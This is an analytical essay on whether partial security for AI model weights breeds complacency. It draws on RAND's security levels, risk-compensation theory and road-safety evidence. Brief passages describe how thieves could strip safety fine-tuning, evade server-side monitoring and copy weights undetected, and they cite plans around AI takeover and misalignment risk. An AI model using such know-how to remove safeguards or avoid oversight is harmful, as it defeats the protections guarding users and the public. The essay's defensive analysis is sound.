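# Does partial security for AI model weights make developers and governments complacent?

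## What weight security protects, and why partial protection might mislead

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic guard the weights of their strongest models. Their defences stop most criminals and make theft by a capable state slower or less likely, but not impossible. Partial security is better than none if nothing else changes, but developers and officials who feel protected may take larger risks, prepare less for a theft, or describe the weights as safer than they are.

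### What a thief gets

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND focused on the weights because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into producing them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival without the weights has to reproduce the computing power, data and research behind them, whereas a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, is harder to keep secret, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

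Once model weights are stolen, the thief can copy them at will, and nobody can recall them or shut them off remotely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that deliberately publishing a model is also irreversible. At least one leading model has already leaked and can't be recalled. RAND cited press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024, and treated one of the two as a debatable example.

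Theft also defeats the model's safeguards. Filters on what users type, monitoring for misuse and the power to close an account all run on the developer's own servers, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids them. Other safeguards are built into the weights by safety fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can undo this by training the model on examples in which it complies. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) judged the loss of safeguards to be much worse than the loss of intellectual property.

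As SecurityWeek pointed out, a skilled intruder can also copy the weights without altering the file, so the developer may never learn of the theft. A year without a detected theft is therefore poor evidence of good security, and overconfident developers may not get the usual correction of finding out they were robbed.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each as the protection a system needs against that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which give a rough staff size, schedule and budget for a single operation by each class.

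| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources and real access |
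| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure behind them |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

No security level guarantees protection. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations in its class. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year, and a handful of the SL5 kind, so whether SL4 suffices against such a government depends on how badly it wants the weights. A developer that calls itself "secure against state hackers" has not said which kind of state operation it can likely stop.

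The requirements rise steeply with each security level. RAND's benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5, with the weights on a completely isolated network except when in production use. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, is meant to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic are now at or below SL3, according to assessments described in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

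A developer can also easily misjudge its own security level in good faith. RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND warned that its own threat estimates were probably too low, because most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years and because many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A developer's level can also fall while its defences stay the same, because attackers improve. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen less-resourced adversaries in particular.

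### What delay buys

With partial security, a developer can realistically hope only to delay theft by a determined state. In a toy model, suppose attackers make *λ* serious attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The average wait for a theft is then 1/(*λp*) years. With four attempts a year and a one-in-four chance of success, that is one year. If security cuts the chance to one in twenty, the average wait grows to five years, but the probability of a theft within the first year is still 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. An official who plans on five safe years has therefore misread the average. The model also leaves out the fact that real attackers learn from their failures.

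The size of the weight file can also delay a theft. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that even a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and that almost nobody, including researchers, needs direct access to the weights. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the systems that store them. Thiergart and colleagues would put a physical limit on the data leaving the enclave that holds the weights, as a backstop in case other defences fail. As a hypothetical example, two terabytes would take about 23 days to pass through a channel capped at one megabyte per second. That leaves plenty of time to respond if somebody notices on day three, but if nobody is watching, the cap does little more than postpone the theft by three weeks.

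Weight security protects the developer's lead time, the period in which it has a capability that its rivals lack. The lead ends when a rival steals the model or builds an equivalent, so security cannot extend it past the point when a rival builds one. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has strong hacking abilities, and the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If the true figure is nine months, defences that would have held for five years protect only nine months of lead, and a theft after two months would still shorten that lead by seven months.

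A developer can use the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave organisations responsible for critical software early access to the model so that they could find weaknesses before attackers had equivalent tools. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sketches a plan in which a company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on keeping AI systems from pursuing unintended goals, and a more ambitious one in which the US government secures one to three years for this work. But no one is obliged to use a lead this way. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a company 1 to 12 months ahead would by default lean towards proceeding, and would accept a large chance of an AI takeover to improve its odds of winning. This is a planning assumption rather than an observation of a real company, but it is a fair description of how the time might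 be used.

### The secrets that are not in the file

Weights are the easiest of a developer's secrets to protect. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights, which are harder to protect. These are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including new architectures and training methods, ways of improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

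Someone who steals weights has one working model immediately. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every model they train. Insights are also small enough that some fit into a sentence, and an employee can give one away at a party. Working with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to insights, including coaxing information out of staff, reading over someone's shoulder, and the risk from former employees. They defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker. The experts judged several of the vectors, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, feasible even for amateurs.

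A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. But then "we are at level 4" is true only of the weights. A foreign laboratory that has learned the training recipe may be able to narrow the developer's lead without obtaining the weights, so a government that treats the weight rating as a measure of how safe the lead is will be overconfident even if the rating is accurate.

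### Three claims and four concepts

The suspicion that partial security does harm bundles together three claims:

1. Developers who feel protected build or deploy riskier models than they otherwise would.
2. They neglect detecting a theft and responding to it.
3. Developers or officials overstate how well protected the weights are.

Each can be true without the others. A company might describe its defences honestly and still train a more dangerous model because it trusts those defences. Another might exaggerate its defences in public while its security team practises responding to a break-in every month.

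Four concepts help to distinguish the causes, which are easily confused. *Risk compensation* is taking more risk because one feels better protected. A climber on a rope, for example, tries a harder route. *Complacency* is taking less care because one mistakenly believes a protection does more than it does, as when a family stops locking the back door because it thinks its burglar alarm alerts the police, when the alarm only rings a bell. *Moral hazard* is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss, and it requires no mistake. A driver might take a rental car down a rutted track knowing that it is fully insured. *Security theater* is a measure that makes people feel safer but does little to protect them, such as a lobby visitors' book that no guard ever reads.

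Taking more risk because of better protection can be sensible. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 20 and its theft would do damage worth 100. If the chance of theft is 50%, the expected damage is 50 and the developer should not build the model. If good security cuts the chance to 10%, the expected damage falls to 10 and building the model makes sense, even though the risk of theft has risen from zero, when there was no model to steal, to 10%. This is risk compensation, and it is reasonable on these numbers. The worry is that the developer will overestimate its security. If it believes the chance of theft is 10% when the true figure is 40%, it expects a net gain of 10 but takes on an expected net loss of 20.

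Moral hazard leads to the same bad decision even when the developer understands the risk. If the developer knows that the chance is 40% but would bear only a quarter of the damage, its own expected loss is 10, so it still goes ahead. Brundage describes how this could happen: a company gets hacked and the public never finds out, so users and national security suffer while the company faces no direct consequences. Better information about security would correct the complacent developer's decision but not this one's. Recklessness alone is therefore weak evidence of complacency, because a company with these incentives would be reckless even if it had no security.

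### What would count as evidence

Strong evidence for the claim about riskier models would be a case in which a developer held a model back, improved its protection, and then released it because the protection had improved. Even this would show only risk compensation. To show that the release was a mistake, one would also need evidence that the developer had misjudged the protection or had left others to bear the damage. If a developer would have trained and released the same model on the same date with worse security, that counts against the claim, and competition makes this quite plausible. A correlation between better security and more dangerous models is nearly worthless as evidence, because the richest companies have both the most dangerous models and the largest security teams, and would have them even if neither influenced the other.

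If developers neglect detection and response, their budgets, staffing and drills should show it. The claim gains support if spending on keeping intruders out displaces spending on finding those already inside, or if developers take longer to discover test intrusions after strengthening their outer defences. It loses support if the two kinds of work grow together, as they would tend to under RAND's scale. The SL2 benchmark already includes funded plans for responding to incidents. SL3 adds decoys for intruders, automated anomaly detection and frequent checks for compromise, on the premise that attackers may already have unexpected access ("assume breach"). A developer that followed the scale faithfully could hardly neglect detection. But RAND left planning for the aftermath of a theft outside the scope of its study, so a company could meet every benchmark without knowing what to do once its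 weights had been stolen.

Overstatement is in principle the easiest of the three to test, by comparing what a developer or official says about security with what independent testers find for the same systems and the same class of attacker. Public statements admitting that security falls short against capable states would be evidence against overstatement. Private assessments that match the public ones would be too, since people can speak carefully in public and still plan as if the weights were safe. In practice, the comparison requires test results that developers have good security reasons to keep confidential.

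## Theory: when a protective measure raises total risk

The expected loss from theft of model weights is *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that someone steals the weights and *H* is the harm if they succeed. Better security lowers *p*, so it raises total risk only if it also causes *H* to rise by a larger factor. A developer's security team works on *p*, while its executives choose *H* when they decide how capable a model to build and store. They base that decision on their own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong.

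The numbers below are invented for illustration. The offset is the share of the protection's benefit that the developer loses by taking more risk.

| Case | True chance of theft | Harm | True expected loss | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new security | 40% | 10 | 4 | |
| New security, same behaviour | 20% | 10 | 2 | 0% |
| New security, more capable model | 20% | 15 | 3 | 50% |
| New security, much more capable model | 20% | 20 | 4 | 100% |
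| Developer believes the chance is 10% and accepts the same perceived loss as before | 20% | 40 | 8 | 300% |

In the last row, the developer believes its loss is still 10% × 40 = 4, but its true loss has doubled because it overrates its security by a factor of two. In general, if a developer judged the chance correctly before the upgrade and keeps its perceived loss constant afterwards, its new loss equals its old loss times the ratio of the true chance to the believed chance. Its loss therefore stays the same if its beliefs are accurate and falls if it underrates its security. But developers don't have to keep their perceived loss constant, and two theories from road safety differ on whether people do.

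### Peltzman's price and Wilde's thermostat

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Peltzman argued that US safety rules had reduced the loss from an accident and that drivers had responded by taking more risks. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarises the theory as a "demand for risk", in which drivers decide how intensively to drive by weighing what they could earn with the time saved against the loss they expect from a crash.

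On this account, a safety device works like a price cut. When a price halves, total spending falls if people buy less than twice as much and rises if they buy more. For a developer, *p* acts as the price of each unit of *H*, so the offset depends on how much the developer gains from extra capability. If the gains level off quickly, the developer builds a slightly stronger model and keeps most of the benefit of its security. If they grow with the logarithm of *H*, the developer does best by doubling *H* whenever *p* halves, which fully offsets the improvement in security. If they grow with the square root of *H*, the developer does best by quadrupling *H*, and the expected loss doubles.

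Developers can raise total risk without making a mistake. Even the developer whose expected loss doubles is better off by its own reckoning, because the extra capability is worth more to it than the extra loss. Outsiders who share the loss but not the gain may well be worse off. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his original statistical work primitive but noted that his critics accept the basic idea of an offsetting response and argue about its size.

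Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis leaves much less room for protection to help. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* compares it to a thermostat. In the theory, people have a level of risk they are comfortable with, and when a safety measure takes them below it, they change their behaviour until they are back. The offset therefore tends towards 100% however good the protection is, and the only lasting remedy is to lower the level of risk people accept. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a published debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, Wilde cited countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Drivers were very cautious at first and accidents fell, but the improvement faded once people realised that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. If developers behaved this way, stronger security for the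 weights would not reduce risk in the long run unless executives also became less willing to take risks.

There are good reasons to doubt that people fully offset every safety measure, and a single measure with a lasting net benefit is enough to refute that claim. A defender of Wilde's theory can answer that people's target level of risk changed. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, treat the target as depending on the costs and benefits that people see in their options. But if the target changes whenever those costs and benefits do, it is hard to distinguish Wilde's theory from Peltzman's. Hoyes et al. also suggest that people may fail to compensate when they have no way to offset the change. Drivers in their simulator who did have a way overcompensated by some measures.

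People can also adjust their behavior to a risk only if they can perceive it. Drivers get constant feedback from near misses, but a developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights, so it can respond only to the security it can see. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* makes the same point about cars: better brakes encourage people to drive faster, but shatterproof windscreens do not, because drivers don't notice them. Likewise, an AI company will probably take more risks because of a security certificate than because of a monitoring system that only its security team thinks about. If so, the worst measures are those that impress executives but do little to prevent theft.

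### The doomed climber

Peltzman and Wilde both need someone to change their behaviour. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", give an argument that doesn't. A rock climber four feet off the ground asks for chalk. You are certain that she will fall at some point. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would fall from higher up and perhaps die rather than break a few bones. You should therefore refuse her the chalk. Their argument against AI safety measures has the same structure:

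1. **Certain Failure.** A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse.** If the first failure comes when AI is more powerful, you should expect a worse outcome overall.
3. **Comparison.** With the safety measure, you expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without it.
4. **Common Decency.** If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

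It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the argument seems sound but its conclusion is highly implausible, and ask which premise to give up. They had failures of AI systems in mind, but the argument also seems to fit delayed weight theft naturally, with security corresponding to the chalk and the theft to the fall.

Certain Failure holds for theft over the long run, but not for each model during the period when it is most valuable. In the earlier toy model, security stretched the average wait for a theft from one year to five. With that security, the developer still has an 86% chance of losing at least one model over ten years, but only about a 14% chance of losing a given model in the nine months before rivals catch up with it. Cappelen and colleagues consider an "Optimist" who rejects Certain Failure because safety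 might improve faster than danger grows. They reply that safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions, that near-perfect protection gets harder and harder to achieve while causing damage takes no precision, and that even an evenly matched contest between safety and danger will sometimes go badly. All three replies apply to computer security, but they are weaker when the defender only has to protect a secret until it loses its value.

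The Comparison premise is almost automatically true. As long as the developer keeps training stronger models, a later thief gets a stronger one, even if nobody at the company feels safer.

The argument has a problem in Getting Worse. Suppose the harm from a theft starts at 10 and grows by 10 every year, and thefts happen at random times.

| Illustrative case | One theft a year on average | One theft every five years on average |
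|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the first theft, with no time limit | 20 | 60 |
| Expected harm over five years if thefts keep happening | 175 | 35 |
| Expected harm over five years if the first theft is also the last | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Expected harm over one year if the first theft is also the last | 9.0 | 2.7 |

The climber argument rests only on the top row, where better security triples the harm from the first theft. But if thefts keep happening, better security cuts the total harm by four fifths. For security to do net harm in this example, the first theft has to prevent all later ones, and the danger has to last longer than five years. An early theft might prevent later ones if the developer noticed it and was frightened into building much stronger defences. Even then, the thief would still have the stolen model and could build on it.

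Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply "Holism". In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack a bigger one, but it is obviously still right to save it. They answer that the example assumes the later attacks are certain and unaffected by what happens to the village, which is doubtful for AI. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and the final disaster may come sooner. This answer again depends on human behaviour, in this case risk compensation by investors. Other Holists hope to learn from the first failure, or think AI's benefits outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that relying on the benefits is a gamble.

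Mitigation offers another way to reject Getting Worse. A developer could use the extra time to help others fix the software flaws that a stolen model would exploit, so that a later theft did less harm than an earlier one. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation unless it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. But they doubt that it could keep up with AI's growing power, and they warn that mitigation that delays failures or spreads them out over time can raise the expected damage. They also allow for measures that both prevent and mitigate, like handles fixed to a cliff, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. A monitored limit on outgoing data is a fair equivalent for weights.

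Their list of exceptions includes locking your front door, because a lock "does not help develop more powerful or dangerous burglaries". Weight security is like the lock if the developer would train the same models without it, and like the chalk if the developer trains stronger models because it has the security. The philosophical argument therefore depends on the same empirical question as the economic one.

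### When rivals spend the safety margin

A safety measure can also change how companies compete. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer AI systems. In its model, each company can get more performance by accepting more risk of disaster, and a safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, explains that each company uses some of the new safety margin to increase performance and get ahead of its rivals, and that competition can push them until the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

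The result depends on where the companies start. Some may already be at the "performance boundary", where further performance gains are prohibitively expensive. They can't convert extra safety into performance, so the improvement always reduces risk. Companies that were holding back have room to speed up, so a small improvement may not reduce the risk they pose. Safety research therefore helps most when developers are already reckless. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) reach a similar conclusion about subsidies in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. They find that under many conditions it is better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one won't give up as much safety to compete.

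In this model, a full offset occurs more easily than net harm. According to Modeling Cooperation, total risk rises only if the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins, and they think this combination is highly unlikely in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) does find that safety improvements can raise total risk in a separate model of rival states. There, too, this happens when the competitors are not yet deploying their riskiest technology, and making it safer tempts them to start.

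Weight security fits these theoretical models imperfectly. In them, disasters come from the technology itself, and a company gets more performance by accepting more risk. A developer can trade security for speed in much the same way, for example by letting more staff work directly with the weights. But a theft also gives a rival the AI model, which an accident doesn't.

### A floor that lowers the level

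Regulation can backfire even if it makes no one feel safer. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises as the product gets safer.

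In their simplest example, costs and revenue are all set to one. If the two companies split the revenue evenly, their formulas give each a safety contribution of 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator then requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the general developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will provide it all rather than abandon the product. Total safety falls to 0.49. The general developer's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's drops from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

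The drop in safety is tiny here, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in this one-attribute game, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The effect tends to be larger when the general developer has the bigger share. A floor at or above the level that the companies would have reached anyway cannot backfire in this way. If the regulator sets floors for both companies slightly above what each would have done, safety improves and both companies earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

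Weight security is also a shared job when a developer rents its data centres. A rule that held only the data-centre operator to a standard slightly below current practice could give the developer a reason to cut its own security spending. A demanding standard for both would avoid this problem.

### The objection from competition

All the behavioural arguments assume that fear of theft was holding the developer back. Suppose instead that the executives were already training the most capable model they could, as fast as they could, because they expected a rival to do so if they didn't. In the safety-performance model, this developer is already at the boundary. Harm is then 10 both before and after the security upgrade, so halving the chance of theft halves the expected loss from 4 to 2. The upgrade keeps its full benefit because there was no restraint for it to remove.

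In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much of AI companies' speed comes from the contest between them. In his model, three companies race from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Each company goes too fast because it wants to beat the others and because it bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed creates. When Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

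These figures support the objection less strongly than they seem to. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that figure. He therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces can't explain. The catastrophe in his model is also a loss of control over AI that doesn't involve theft. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a laboratory game with two human players, linking risky choices to a player's position in the race.

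In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give conditions for the objection to hold. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because at least one company would gain by abandoning it. When the risk is high, racing at full speed regardless is not an equilibrium. In between, both outcomes are possible, and a company will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

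For one set of values they use, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the danger is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety research, and the companies have settled on restraint, so they stay level with safety research and face no risk of disaster. If a protective measure then cuts the danger to 0.4, the companies start racing, and their risk rises from zero to 0.4. But if the danger had been 0.4 to begin with, they would already have been racing, and a measure that cut it to 0.2 would simply have halved their risk. The objection from competition is that AI developers are in this second position with respect to theft. That is plausible, partly because the theft of one company's weights doesn't obviously end its profits, let alone its competitor's.

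Security might still speed up a race that fear of theft never slowed, because a lead is worth more to a developer that can keep it. Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, partly because none could get ahead. Theft is a much less complete form of sharing, since it benefits one thief, usually after a delay. But by the same logic, a developer that expects its model to be stolen within months has less to gain by rushing to build it, and good security restores the incentive. This effect depends on how much business the developer would lose to a theft, which may be very little if the thief is a foreign intelligence agency that sells nothing.

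The objection also covers only the choice of which model to build. The harm from a theft depends on the model's capabilities, how quickly the developer notices the theft, and how it responds. A company already developing models as fast as it can may be unable to build anything more dangerous, but it can still cancel its theft-response drills because it now considers theft unlikely.

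## Experiments and accident data on how individuals respond to protection

Most of the evidence on whether people take more risks when they are better protected comes from road traffic, where governments introduce safety rules on known dates and police record deaths. Pedestrian deaths are a useful test because seat belts don't protect people on foot. If these deaths rise after drivers start wearing belts, careless driving is a plausible cause.

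### Car standards and seat belt laws

In 1975 Peltzman studied the first US vehicle safety standards, which required belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He estimated how many people would have died without the standards by fitting a model to earlier accident rates, using variables such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, and projecting it forward (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). Actual deaths were no lower than the projection, while deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and property damage had increased. This implies that changes in driving offset about 100% of the standards' expected reduction in deaths.

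The projection is the weak point in Peltzman's method. If the model left out anything else that made the roads more dangerous after 1965, the method attributes its effect to drivers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as truck traffic and the weight of cars. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Peltzman's estimate of 100% offsetting is weak evidence because it fell to roughly zero when the data changed.

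Seat belt laws offer a better test, because different places adopted them at different times. Vrolix reports two influential early studies, by Harvey and Durbin (1986) in Britain and Evans and Graham (1991) in the United States. The strongest later study is Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) replicated it and added 22 years of data in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. In the table, "primary" laws let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while "secondary" laws require another offence first.

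| Study | Data | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin | Britain, monthly, 1969–1984 | 23% fewer casualties among car drivers | Pedestrian deaths up 7.8%, cyclist deaths up 13.4% |
| Evans and Graham | 50 US states, 1975–1987 | About 8% fewer deaths | Under secondary laws, deaths up 8.7% for pedestrians, 14.3% for cyclists and 3.4% for motorcyclists |
| Cohen and Einav | 50 US states and Washington, DC, 1983–1997 | 4–6% fewer deaths | No clear effect |
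| Anderson and colleagues | The same places, 1983–2019 | 5–9% fewer deaths under primary laws | No clear effect in the main models, increases in a few variants |

The two early studies look like good evidence for compensation, although Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes. But the American figures imply only a modest offset, because far fewer people die outside cars than in them. Cohen and Einav count roughly 35,000 deaths a year in cars and 5,000 outside. An 8% fall in the first group would prevent 2,800 deaths, while a 9% rise in the second would add 450, offsetting about 16% of the gain.

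Cohen and Einav also show that compensation can easily appear in the data when it isn't there. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of states finds that higher belt use goes with more deaths, both inside and outside cars. This looks like Peltzman's effect, but the pattern disappeared when they compared each state with itself over time. When they looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, they found that belts reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among anyone else.

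The main weakness of Cohen and Einav's study is noise, because few people die outside cars in any one state and they had no data on how much people walked or cycled. At the top of the 95% range in their two main models, extra deaths outside cars could have cancelled about 20% of the lives saved in one model and 40% in the other. Anderson and colleagues also found no effect on people outside cars in their main models. However, when they gave populous states more weight, a switch from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four models, so compensation as large as Cohen and Einav's upper estimates is hard to rule out.

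Pedestrian deaths also don't measure the extra risk that drivers impose on themselves. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, note that crash tests and police reports suggest that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. They attribute the gap to methods that look only at crashes and ignore drivers' behaviour. A crash test can't show, for example, whether wearing a belt made a driver more willing to drive on an icy road.

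Much of this gap arises, though, because the larger figure is the benefit to one person who buckles up, whereas a law changes the behaviour of only some drivers. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 31% of people wore belts before the laws, and a primary law raised that by about 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, such a law should cut deaths in cars by about 11.5%. Anderson and colleagues found a cut of 5% to 9%, so between a fifth and just over half of the expected benefit did not appear. Compensation may explain some of that shortfall. Selection probably explains some too, since the drivers who obey a new belt law tend to be the cautious ones, who were less likely to crash anyway.

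Direct observations of drivers also conflict. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column by a safety researcher, describes a Dutch experiment in which people who never wore seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. But observers who compared drivers in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia before and after Newfoundland's belt law found no such change in speed or following distance. The drivers in the Dutch experiment were hard-core non-users wearing an unfamiliar belt, so their behavior may reveal little about people who wear one every day.

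### Taxis with better brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car stays stable and the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* used these brakes to test Wilde's theory that drivers restore their old level of risk. Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, so the comparison wasn't skewed by cautious people buying safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

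Drivers with and without anti-lock brakes had different types of crash but showed no overall difference in crash rates. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Damn Interesting's *The Balance of Risk*, a popular account, adds that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and took tighter turns.

This is the best-known evidence for a full offset, and the random assignment makes it better than most. Still, finding no detectable difference doesn't show that the drivers cancelled the whole benefit. Engineers had predicted from German crash records that anti-lock brakes would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. A trial with two equal groups needs between 1,200 and 2,800 crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The brakes may also have been less useful on the road than they looked on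 the test track. TRL, a transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that some drivers can't benefit from the system even when they understand it.

Racing drivers are a more extreme case. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that in Formula One between 1963 and 1973, safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. These drivers were surely trying to win already, yet fear of death had apparently been holding them back. This bears on the objection that AI developers already race as fast as they can, so better security can't speed them up. But an AI executive has no comparable personal stake in whether someone steals the weights.

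### Helmets and masks

People might also respond to protection by taking more of the risks that it does nothing to reduce. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study. They randomly assigned 39 to wear the tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap. Each person then inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen. Every pump earned fictional money, but the balloon could burst at any point up to the 128th pump, and anyone who hadn't banked the money before it burst lost it. On balloons that didn't burst, the helmet group averaged 40 pumps and the cap group 31, a moderate difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking, and anxiety didn't explain the difference.

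This evidence is much too weak to suggest that a well-guarded data centre might make executives bolder about everything. It comes from one small experiment with no real money at stake, and Gamble and Walker tentatively explain the result by social priming, a field with a poor record of replication. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* calls the idea that people compensate in an unrelated area of life "arguably more speculative" than compensation within the same area. The helmet group's choices also weren't reckless. If every bursting point was equally likely, the best strategy was to stop at 64 pumps, and stopping at 40 earns about 17% more on average than stopping at 31.

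Research on actual cycling gives little reason to think that helmets make people ride more dangerously. A 2019 systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found little to no support for the idea. However, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet, and another in which helmets made no difference to speed. Gamble and Walker discuss an experiment by Fyhri and Phillips in which people rode downhill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users rode more cautiously without one, but people who didn't normally wear helmets didn't speed up when they put one on. This suggests that an AI developer might change nothing when its security improves, but still slow down if it learned that its defences had failed.

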